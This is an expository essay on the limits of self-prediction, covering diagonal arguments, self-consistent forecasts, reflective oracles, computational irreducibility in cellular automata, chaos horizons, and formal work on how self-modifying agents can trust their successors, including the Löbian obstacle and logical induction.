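Wani and colleagues recommend blocking the path from the description of the current run, through the predictor, to any setting that can still affect the result. The equipment can still respond to its sensors, log its predictions, and use them in later runs. Systems that correct errors in quantum computers in real time already meet this requirement, because they process measurement data and have no access to their own programs. Blocking the path removes the obstacle to prediction but does not supply a good predictor. It also prevents the equipment from adjusting a run in response to its own forecast of that run.

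### How often a predictor has to fail

Infinitely many contrarian programs defeat any given predictor, because adding lines that do nothing to one of them produces a different program that behaves the same way. But the argument does not show that contrarian programs make up a large share of the programs anyone wants to predict. Wani and colleagues stress that their result concerns the worst case, and that a predictor may still be accurate on the vast majority of tasks that do not involve self-reference.

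A predictor can also avoid error by giving no answer. Suppose a contrarian program prints 1 whenever it receives no prediction. A predictor that outputs nothing about this program makes no false prediction, just as a sound but incomplete checker approves nothing bad. The predictor might even contain enough information to work out that the program will print 1, but if it output that prediction, the program would print 0.

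In practice, how many predictions fail depends largely on whether the predicted systems have any reason to defy them. People don't defy every prediction they hear. Someone who is told that she will help a neighbour mend a shed may go and help, but she may refuse if she suspects that the predictor is trying to manipulate her. For someone like her, hearing a prediction is sure to make it false only if she has a reason to reject it and knows that she does.

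The argument doesn't apply to predictions that the system never learns. I can write down what a friend will order in a restaurant, seal the note in an envelope and be right, even if my friend would have defied the prediction on reading it. A system could likewise predict itself if its predicting part shared nothing with its acting part until the action was over. But Scriven's version of the paradox shows that the acting part must also be unable to work out the prediction for itself. A system that keeps its predictions from its acting part can't use them to decide what to do now.

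### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Sometimes a public prediction can be correct even though people react against it. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will receive a share p of the vote. Some supporters stay at home if the candidate seems safe, so the actual share falls as the forecast rises, according to the formula

$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p.$$

A forecast of 80 per cent would produce a result of 40 per cent, and a forecast of 40 per cent would produce 60. The pollster needs a forecast that equals the result it produces. Solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p gives p of about 0.533. If the pollster announces that the candidate will receive 53.3 per cent of the vote, the voters react and the candidate receives 53.3 per cent.

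Such a forecast exists whenever the result depends continuously on the forecast. Both are shares between 0 and 1, so the result cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the two must therefore equal zero somewhere. In 1954, Herbert Simon published an argument of this kind about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published one about public predictions in economics.

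This argument does not apply to the contrarian program because the program's response is not continuous. It prints 1 after a forecast of 0 and 0 after a forecast of 1. Letting the predictor state a probability does not help if the program prints 0 whenever the stated probability of a 1 is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. The actual probability of a 1 then jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half, so it never equals the forecast. If the program instead printed 1 with probability 1 − p after reading a forecast of p, a forecast of one half would be correct, but it would not help anyone tell which digit was coming.

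A predictor may be unable to find a self-consistent forecast even when one exists. The pollster has to know the formula or discover it by trial and error, and real elections rarely allow a second try. There may also be several such forecasts. If voters like to back the winner, forecasts of victory and of defeat could each come true, and the pollster would in effect be choosing the result. At the extreme, a system that always follows the prediction it receives makes every prediction correct.

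A self-consistent prediction can also lead to a bad decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It has access to its own source code and searches for proofs about what it would receive in each case. Given enough time, it finds a proof that if it takes the ten it will receive nothing, so it takes the five. This statement is true only because the program never takes the ten, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. Taking the five also prevents the error from being exposed.

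### Reflective oracles

Randomness can provide the continuity that contrarian programs lack. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, an imaginary component that answers questions about programs that may toss coins, including programs that call the oracle. Each question is whether a given program prints 1 with a probability greater than a given number q. For any program that is certain to print a digit and stop, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than q and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

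A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then do the opposite: print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would always print 0. If it were less, the oracle would have to answer no, and the program would always print 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, where the oracle may answer at random. It answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 the other half, and neither answer is wrong. Asking many times and using the majority answer would not help the program, because the majority of fair coin tosses is also equally likely to go either way. A fixed-point theorem, related to the argument about the election but more general, shows that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for all programs at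 once.

Reflective oracles allow agents to reason about a world that contains agents like themselves. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, cannot do this. Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so none of those environments can contain AIXI itself. If an agent and its environment can both call a reflective oracle, the agent can make predictions about other agents as powerful as itself.

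No computer can run a reflective oracle either. Suppose an ordinary program could estimate, even roughly, the odds with which the oracle gives each answer. A new contrarian program could then estimate the odds for the question about itself and print 0 if the estimated chance of a yes was one half or more, and 1 otherwise. Because this program tosses no coins, if it prints 0, its probability of printing 1 is zero, so the oracle is certain to say no and the estimate should have been close to zero. If it prints 1, the oracle is certain to say yes and the estimate should have been close to one. Both cases contradict the rule the program used to choose its digit. Programs can therefore call the oracle for answers but cannot calculate its odds. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can make an endless series of guesses that converge on the odds of some reflective oracle,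 but nobody can calculate at any stage how close the latest guess is.

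## The argument that prediction costs as much as running the system

The diagonal argument requires a system that reacts against predictions, but another family of limits, which concerns time, can affect systems that don't. If the only way to find out what a system will do is to carry out the same computation, nobody can know the result much earlier without a faster computer. The system can't run faster than itself, so it can't know its own result much earlier either.

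### Simulating oneself

A program that has its own text can try to predict itself by running a copy. Simulation normally takes extra steps, because the program has to look up each of the copy's instructions, work out its effect and record the result. Suppose it takes ten steps to simulate one. After 1,000 steps, the program has simulated the first 100 steps of its copy. The copy is running the same program, so in those 100 steps it has simulated 10 steps of a copy of its own, and that copy has simulated one step of another.

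Suppose the program gives its answer at step 1,000. To reach that answer in the copy, it would have to simulate 1,000 steps, which takes 10,000 steps of its own. If it waits for the copy's answer before giving its own, the copy waits too, and neither ever answers. A more efficient simulator doesn't solve the problem. If each simulated step takes k steps, then after t steps the program has simulated at most t/k steps of its copy. Since k can't be less than one if the program simulates every step, it can't reach its own answer early this way.

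An outside observer with a computer a hundred times as fast could simulate the program and, despite the tenfold slowdown, have the answer in a tenth of the time the program takes. The program may also be able to predict its own output without simulating itself. If its code counts to a million and then prints 0, it can get the answer from the last line and skip the counting. Ruling out every method of faster self-prediction, not just simulation, takes a different proof.

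### A predictor with a time limit

If the procedure predict from the diagonal argument always answers within T steps, and its contrarian program needs c steps for everything except the call to predict, then the contrarian program finishes within T + c steps, and the prediction about it is wrong. For example, if T is a million and c is 2,000, a predictor that always answers within a million steps is wrong about a program that finishes within 1,002,000 steps.

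Because the contrarian program contains its own copy of the predictor, an external predictor with the same method and time limit is also wrong about it. The external predictor can be right if it runs longer, but a predictor that the program itself calls cannot. If simulating one step takes ten steps, a simulator with a limit of 10(T + c) steps is right about every program that finishes within T + c steps. It is still wrong about a new contrarian program that calls this simulator and therefore runs slightly longer than it does.

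The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, turns this into a statement about problems. A problem here is an infinite collection of yes-or-no questions, and its difficulty is the number of steps a program needs to answer a question of length $n$. By the theorem, programs given sufficiently more time can always solve more problems. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a version for two-tape Turing machines, in which some problems can be solved in about $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps but not in $n^2$.

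The proof constructs a single procedure that differs from every program that finishes within a time limit on at least one input. Given the number k, the procedure simulates the kth program on the input k, up to that limit, and reverses the answer. It has to be able to simulate all of these programs, and simulation adds overhead, so the theorem needs a gap between the two running times.

Zwirn and Delahaye show that, as a consequence, no one can speed up a universal machine (one that can run any program it receives as input) by more than roughly a factor of $\log^2 n$ on all inputs. A larger speedup would also speed up the programs the machine runs, including some that the hierarchy theorem shows must be slow.

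These theorems ignore constant factors. We can always redesign a Turing machine to take, say, a tenth as many steps on long computations, mainly by packing several symbols into one. The theorems therefore don't rule out a predictor ten times faster than the system it predicts, which would be very useful in practice.

### Lloyd's deciders

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applied the time-limited proof to deciders, his term for anything that takes in a question, processes it and answers yes or no. Failing to answer by a deadline counts as no. For example, a dog that has not decided in time to flee has to fight.

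Suppose a general method could always predict any decider's answer within the deadline. Someone could then use it to build a new decider that also meets the deadline but contradicts the method's prediction on some question, by the same reversal as in the hierarchy theorem. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. The same is true of deciders that answer questions about themselves, and Lloyd concludes: "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself."

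He thinks this explains why people feel free. Even if the laws of physics determine a decision, the person making it generally has to go through the process of deciding to find out what they will choose. This explanation doesn't apply to a thermostat, because it is too simple to model itself and anyone can predict what it will do.

Lloyd sometimes claims more than this, writing that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as we use to make them. But the proof shows only that every general method is too slow for some decisions, and it establishes nothing about the average. Lloyd himself gives a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length and always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew all along what he would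 order because she had seen him order before, and she didn't need to simulate his brain.

### Rule 30

Stephen Wolfram claims more broadly in *A New Kind of Science* that the need to run the whole computation is common, not confined to specially built cases. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running it. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives its position at any date without calculating the positions in between.

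Wolfram's favourite candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, a cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a rule for producing the next row. If p, q and r are the old colours of a cell's left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour, its new colour is p + q + r + qr, counting an even total as 0 and an odd total as 1. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are:

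```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The left side of the pattern shows some regularity, but the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram offers prizes for answering three questions: whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. Running the rule directly takes about $n^2$ updates of single cells, so the last question is whether some shortcut does much better.

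Dropping the term qr from the formula gives Rule 150, which has such a shortcut. Its centre column is entirely black, but the column beside it contains both colours. The colour of the nth cell in that column, counting the starting row as the first, depends on how many zeros n ends with in binary. The cell is white if that number is even and black if it is odd. One million has twenty binary digits and ends in six zeros, so the millionth cell is white. Running the rule to reach that cell would take about a trillion updates.

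Wolfram attributes all the complexity of Rule 30 to the nonlinear term qr, but a nonlinear term doesn't guarantee irreducibility. Rule 22 also has nonlinear terms. Under that rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for the number of black cells in any row of the pattern that grows from one black cell. Row 1,000, for example, has 64. It isn't known whether Rule 30, which is less symmetrical, allows anything comparable.

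Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible. In a billion steps, the centre column has not become periodic, and 500,025,038 of its cells were black, very close to half. He has also tried statistical tests and neural networks without finding a usable regularity. He acknowledges that this is not a proof. Proving that no shortcut exists requires ruling out every possible faster program, and the lower bounds that mathematicians can prove on the time a particular computation needs are mostly very weak, often little more than the time needed to read the input.

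*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that Rule 30's centre column never settles on one colour, though it might still settle into another repeating pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers machines with a fixed number of internal states that find the colour of the nth cell by reading the binary digits of n from last to first. The shortcut for Rule 150 is a machine of this type with only a few states. One for Rule 30's centre column would need at least 8,191, and the result does not rule out a shortcut with that many or more.

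A computation may not need all the intermediate results it appears to need. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995, Simon Plouffe discovered a way to find a binary digit without them. His method still takes work at least proportional to n, so skipping the earlier digits doesn't make distant ones easy to compute.

### What is proved about Rule 110

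More is known about Rule 110, another automaton with two colours. A white cell becomes black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell becomes white if both its neighbours are black. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives an explicit way to translate any Turing machine into a starting row from which the automaton carries out the machine's computation. Rule 110 is therefore universal. Researchers first assumed it would be exponentially slower than the machine it simulates, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that the slowdown is only polynomial.

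It follows that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P translates into it efficiently. If many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 drastically faster than by going row by row, they could speed up every problem in P in the same way. Most computer scientists doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

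*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and states that computing a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". P-completeness does not establish this, because a method that took $n^{1.5}$ steps instead of $n^2$ would be a real shortcut and would not contradict any proven result. The P-completeness result also concerns starting rows in general, including those that encode difficult computations. As Wolfram points out, universality shows that such rows exist, but not how hard it is to predict the automaton from any particular row.

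Wolfram's general argument has the same gap. He reasons that a universal system can emulate any system that might outrun it, so anything that systematically outran it would have to outrun itself. Zwirn and Delahaye prove something close to this for universal machines as a whole. Wolfram extends the argument to ordinary complex processes with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. The principle is a conjecture, and Rule 30 is not even known to be universal, so his statement that many of the systems in his book are "no doubt" irreducible is a confident expectation.

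### A formal definition

Wolfram did not define irreducibility precisely. Taken literally, it means that any program predicting a system's final state must go through the same states as the system. A program could too easily avoid this by going through slightly altered versions of all the states and correcting only the last one, even though this is not a real shortcut.

Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow for approximate copies of the path. Let f(n) be the nth state of a process, and let T(n) be the time the most efficient program takes to reach f(n) by producing f(1), f(2) and so on in order. They call f irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n produces, along the way, data from which one fixed procedure can quickly recover each earlier state. "Quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per state, as n grows.

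They then prove that an irreducible process cannot be predicted faster than by running it, apart from constant factors. If f is irreducible, any program that computes f(n) leaves a trace of each earlier state, and adding the recovery procedure turns these traces into the states themselves. There are about n states to recover, so the additions take negligible time compared with T(n). The enlarged program produces every state in order, so it must take at least about T(n) steps, and the original program must therefore take nearly as long.

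The definition gives the idea a clear meaning, but Zwirn and Delahaye leave proving that any explicit process satisfies it as an open problem. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number and $2^n$ written in base 10. The last looks doubtful because repeated squaring, with an extra doubling where needed, gives $2^{1000}$ in 14 multiplications instead of 999 doublings. With fast multiplication, this method should need far fewer operations on digits than computing every power up to $2^n$, and Zwirn and Delahaye prove that an irreducible function allows no such saving.

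The choice of base also matters, because in binary $2^n$ is a 1 followed by n zeros. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) notes evidence that irreducibility can depend on how one represents a problem. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) reports that no one had yet demonstrated that Rule 110 meets the formal definition of irreducibility.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, suspect that we should ask what a predictor has to represent rather than how fast it runs. They imagine scanning a cook's flat in the evening and simulating him in a locked safe to find out what he will make for breakfast. He makes an omelette because he remembers his late wife. They ask whether the computer had to represent that memory to predict the omelette, even if it finishes after breakfast. They conjecture that a universal machine can reproduce the outputs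 of most other machines only by some form of step-by-step simulation, however long it takes. If so, a complete predictor of a system would usually have to contain something close to the system itself. They tried several ways of making the conjecture precise but could not settle it.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos is a separate obstacle to prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially, so a forecaster with imperfect measurements eventually can no longer predict it. Irreducibility doesn't depend on measurement error. The starting row of Rule 30 is known exactly, and the only difficulty is the computation needed to find later rows.

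Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines chaos with Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that an agent cannot, in general, determine how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. The agent has a reasoning system R, a predictor P and an internal model M that partly describes both. If the starting error is ε, Ganguly takes the error after time t to be at least $C\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$, where C is a constant and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The error therefore reaches a tolerance δ no later than

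$$T(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}.$$

With λ = 1 per day, C = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the horizon is about 6.9 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend it only to 13.8 days.

This part is standard, as Ganguly says. His own proposition is that R cannot compute the agent's true horizon for arbitrary deterministic environments with positive λ. He labels the argument a proof sketch, and it omits the most important steps.

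He says that checking the predictor for all future times "relates to the halting problem". Proving this would require a way to turn any program into a chaotic environment whose horizon reveals whether the program stops, and he does not give one. He also uses the shadowing lemma to argue that the agent cannot prove where its accuracy ends. But the lemma is not about provability; it guarantees that, in certain chaotic systems, some true trajectory with a slightly different starting point stays close to a computed one.

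The appeal to Gödel is also incomplete. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Ganguly observes that "the error stays within bounds" is, like consistency, a claim about all cases. But formal systems prove many claims about all cases. He would need to show that a proof of the error claim would also yield a proof of consistency. He only asserts that some combination of R, P and M must make the claim true and unprovable.

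The proposition may still be true, because a broad enough class of chaotic environments could include some with computers inside them, but it fails for many individual environments. For example, repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part each time, is a chaotic process, yet a forecast's error doubles at each step while it is small. An error of $2^{-20}$ reaches one quarter after exactly 18 steps, and an agent could easily prove this about its own forecasts.

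Ganguly suggests that the errors language models accumulate in long chains of reasoning may reflect a finite horizon of this kind. He offers this as an illustration, not an empirical finding. Such errors could also come from ordinary mistakes early in the chain, which better training might reduce.

### Worst cases and trained networks

Even if a "no shortcuts" theorem were true, developers could still make some useful predictions. If they have enough compute to run a system twice, they can give a copy the same input and the same random numbers in an isolated test, then look at the result before the original acts. This takes as much computation as running the system itself, and it works only if they have the input in advance and the original can wait.

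Most of the theorems also concern exact outcomes. Someone who cannot predict every word of an answer may easily predict that it will be in French. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only some features. For some automata that look irreducible, the features it keeps are predictable.

The main weakness is that the time-limited proofs, like the diagonal argument they extend, concern the worst case, so they give no reason to think a particular trained network resembles the programs they construct. Zwirn and Delahaye also point out that irreducibility makes sense only for an infinite series of questions. For any single question, the fastest program is one that already contains the answer and prints it. A network with fixed parameters and a limit on input length can receive only finitely many inputs, so in principle a table could hold all its answers. The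 table would be far too large to build, but its existence in principle means theorems about what happens as n grows without limit do not directly apply to the network.

One could ask instead whether a much smaller computation gives the same outputs as a given network. For some networks, there may well be no such computation. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the obvious way to find the thousandth token is to generate the 999 before it. But if the prompt asks for the same word a thousand times and the model complies, a much simpler program can predict the output. Wolfram has extended his ideas about irreducibility to machine learning, but no general theorem establishes that a given trained network is irreducible.

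## Trusting a future self whose actions cannot be predicted

Someone may have good reason to trust a system without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, this gave them a well-founded belief that it was trying to win and would reason effectively towards that end. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that the programmers could have predicted every move by working through its computations on paper. In principle they could, but they would have been running the program by hand, very slowly.

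An agent that designs another agent, or rewrites its own code, is in the same position as those programmers. The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into the problem when he tried to write about machines more intelligent than people. In a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares gave the name Vingean reflection to an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. They argue that such an agent has to reason abstractly about its successor's actions because it can't foresee them in detail (MIRI, *New report*). Similarly, a chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what those thoughts will be, but expects them to help.

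The usual theory of rational choice doesn't allow for a future self whose actions can't be predicted. It assumes an ideal agent that works backwards from the end, settling what it would do in every later situation before choosing its first action. An agent that can't do this has to rely on a general statement, such as "whatever action my successor takes will be safe". Its reasoning then refers to the successor's actions only through phrases like "for every action", which logicians call quantifiers.

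### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine an agent with a default action, which might be to do nothing, and an intelligent component, the suggester, that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester may propose another action, together with a formal proof that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and the default otherwise. Anyone who believes that the proof system proves only true statements can see that this agent never does worse, in expectation, than its default.

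Now suppose the agent is considering a rewrite that would leave behind a successor of the same design. Call an action safe if it is at least as good as the successor's default, let T be the system of axioms and rules that both agents use, and write □φ for "T proves φ". By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that for every action a,

$$\text{the successor takes } a \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(a).$$

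The parent must prove that if the successor takes an action a, then a is safe. The missing step is □Safe(a) → Safe(a), which says that if T proves an action safe, it is safe. The designers relied on this step when they decided that the parent could be trusted, but the parent cannot use it. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves □φ → φ for a statement φ, then T proves φ itself. If T contained the missing step for every action, it would therefore prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

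The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", written ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Such sentences exist for much the same reason that programs can obtain their own text. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) lists three further conditions. Whenever T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. T proves that if A and "A implies B" are both provable, so is B. T also proves that whatever is provable is provably provable, or □A → □□A. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

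1. T proves half of the equivalence, ψ → (□ψ → φ). By the first two conditions, it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. By the third condition, □ψ → □□ψ, so □ψ → □φ.
3. Combining this with the assumption □φ → φ gives □ψ → φ.
4. By the other half of the equivalence, □ψ → φ implies ψ. T has now proved ψ.
5. Since T has proved ψ, it also proves □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is the false statement 0 = 1, since □φ → φ is then equivalent to the statement that T is consistent.

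The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent formal reasoner cannot, in general, trust whatever a reasoner with the same axioms proves. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, will refuse even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself. If it knew which action its successor would take and had the proof, it could check the proof, but then it would have done the successor's thinking. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, encountered the obstacle while studying tiling agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

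This problem also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than continuing unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that to prove this, the machine has to show that continuing unchanged would be worse. But it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one. So the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

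An agent can have trouble trusting even its own notes. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of questions left open by a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that runs short of memory, proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. The logician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "I proved φ", "I proved that I proved φ" and so on as if each were φ. This makes the notebook usable but does not remove the original obstacle.

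The obstacle blocks only one line of reasoning, from "my successor will have proved this" to "this is true". Suppose the successor's code passes every motor command through a routine that caps the speed. The parent can still prove that the cap will hold by reading that routine, whatever else the successor concludes. The obstacle matters when safety depends on the successor's judgement, and that judgement is the main reason for building a more intelligent successor.

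### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a future self can be as bad as too little. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when or by whom. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. The agent reasons this way at every step, so it never presses the button.

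A deadline would stop this, because the agent would have no later self to rely on at the last step. Without a deadline, every step of the reasoning looks valid as long as the agent trusts its successor's proofs.

An agent that uses ZFC escapes the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't conclude that the button will be pressed just because its later self will have proved that it will be, so it can't justify waiting. If pressing the button is its default, it does so. Any solution to the obstacle must therefore let an agent approve good successors without letting it pass the work on forever.

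An agent that copies another faces a similar difficulty. Suppose it sees an exact duplicate of itself finish a long calculation and choose an action. The agent could save time by doing the same, since the duplicate takes only actions it has proved safe. A comment on *Vingean Reflection* objects that someone could then tell the agent, "You are about to take action a." The agent would reason that it takes only safe actions, conclude that a is safe, and take it, whatever a was. The summary's remedy is to require that the duplicate reached its decision without copying anyone, so that some agent has checked the action.

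### Trusting a different theory

The simplest way around the obstacle is for the parent to trust a weaker theory than its own. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_1$ be ZFC with an added rule that whatever ZFC proves is true. In general, $T_{n+1}$ adds the same rule about $T_n$. This avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because no theory in the series includes this rule about itself. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve another successor in this way. Starting with $T_{1000}$ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the limit is still fixed in advance, and each successor can prove less than its parent.

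Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that avoids this limit. Each theory trusts the next one, but only about statements that a property holds at all times, where a computer could check the property up to any given time. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form if a computer can simulate the world. If such a statement is false, the property fails at some definite time. "The button will be pressed eventually" does not have this form, because no finite wait can refute it. The agent therefore cannot use this kind of trust to justify putting off pressing the button.

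Such an agent can rewrite itself indefinitely, but it has to move to a new theory each time. It can't trust an exact copy of itself, so it has a reason to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code. *Vingean Reflection* reports that an agent with another design, model polymorphism, can trust an exact copy of itself, though only for some of its goals. Both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox therefore have solutions, but according to the summary, none of them is satisfactory.

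In *Working through a small tiling result*, the parent proves that its successor will have a proof of safety, rather than proving safety directly. This avoids the step that Löb's theorem blocks. But someone outside the system still has to believe that what the system proves is true, and according to the post, the method is likely to be brittle.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recalls Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano and three colleagues showed that a system can have nearly perfect knowledge of its own probabilities, a property they called probabilistic reflection. If the system's probability for a statement lies strictly between two numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact.

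To see why this is consistent, let G be the sentence "The system gives G a probability below one half." As with the program that queries a reflective oracle about itself, any probability other than exactly one half leads to a contradiction. The system can know that the probability it gives G lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower range around one half, but it can't be certain whether that probability is below one half.

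The scheme therefore loses very little precision. But Demski and colleagues note that no feasible computation can carry it out, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems are. When the workshop summary was written, it was apparently also unknown whether the scheme overcame the Löbian obstacle.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, can in principle run on a computer. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. We can think of these probabilities as market prices, so if a statement has a probability of 90 per cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true sells for 90 cents. The method guarantees that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

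This leads to a kind of self-trust. Suppose the system regularly gave statements lower probabilities today than it expected to give them next month. A trader could buy tickets today and sell them next month at a profit, so in the long run the system has to stop doing this. Roughly, conditional on its later self giving a statement a probability above 90 per cent, the system already gives that statement at least about 90 per cent. It doesn't need to know which statements its later self will believe. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the system never treats its later self as infallible.

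The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no stated limit on how long that takes. Demski and colleagues warn that the system's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, whereas the parent in the Löbian problem has to approve its successor's actions. A successor could have excellent beliefs and still use them to pursue a different goal.

### Changing the logic of belief

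Ahrenbach applies Löb's theorem to logics that describe what an agent knows or believes. If we read □φ as "the agent knows φ", then □φ → φ means that whatever the agent knows is true. Philosophers usually take this as part of what "know" means. The most widely used logic of knowledge, S5, has this as an axiom for every statement, and also implies that when an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If the agent can consider self-referential sentences, Löb's conditions are met, and S5 implies that the agent knows every statement, including the false ones.

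The standard logic of belief assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, not that its beliefs are true. Even this assumption is too strong. If the agent never believes a contradiction, then "if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true" holds trivially, because the condition is never met. The agent can work this out, and by Löb's theorem it then believes the contradiction.

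Ahrenbach proposes two logics, which he calls "Löb-safe", that avoid these results. Any such logic has to give up something. He argues that a humanlike reasoner must be able to handle self-reference, and he is unwilling to give up the principle that knowledge is true without a substantial philosophical defence. One candidate for removal is the assumption that agents always know what they know. Without it, an agent may know something without realising it, as people certainly do.

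An agent that acts on proofs can't use this option. Provability in ZFC satisfies Löb's conditions, and describing the agent in another logic doesn't change what its axioms can prove. A Löb-safe logic could help only if someone built an agent whose beliefs followed it.

### Agents that predict their own choices

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) treats an agent's trust in itself as a matter of what it expects and prefers. The paper studies a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. This agent plans only its next action and predicts its later ones the same way it predicts the rest of the world.

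An agent of this sort can learn when not to trust itself. Wyeth gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI assumes it will control its own future actions, so it would keep entering those rooms, planning to behave properly each time. The modified agent can learn from experience that it misbehaves there.

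But an agent may also distrust itself for no good reason. Suppose an agent swims very well and wants to reach another island, but could choose to sink once it is in the water. If it isn't sure that it would choose to swim, it may stay on the shore and never find out. An agent that planned the whole crossing in advance would avoid this problem, but it would make the robot's mistake of assuming that its plan controls its later actions.

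Wyeth offered a theorem to show when self-trust is enough. He claimed, roughly, that an agent that is nearly certain it will keep choosing by the same rule does nearly as well as possible. He has since marked the theorem as "currently broken", because the proof overlooks that the agent may undervalue actions it never takes. He suggests a possible repair but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

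Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not want to modify the other agent when given the chance. A property of an agent tiles if the agent's earlier selves trust its later selves to keep that property. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

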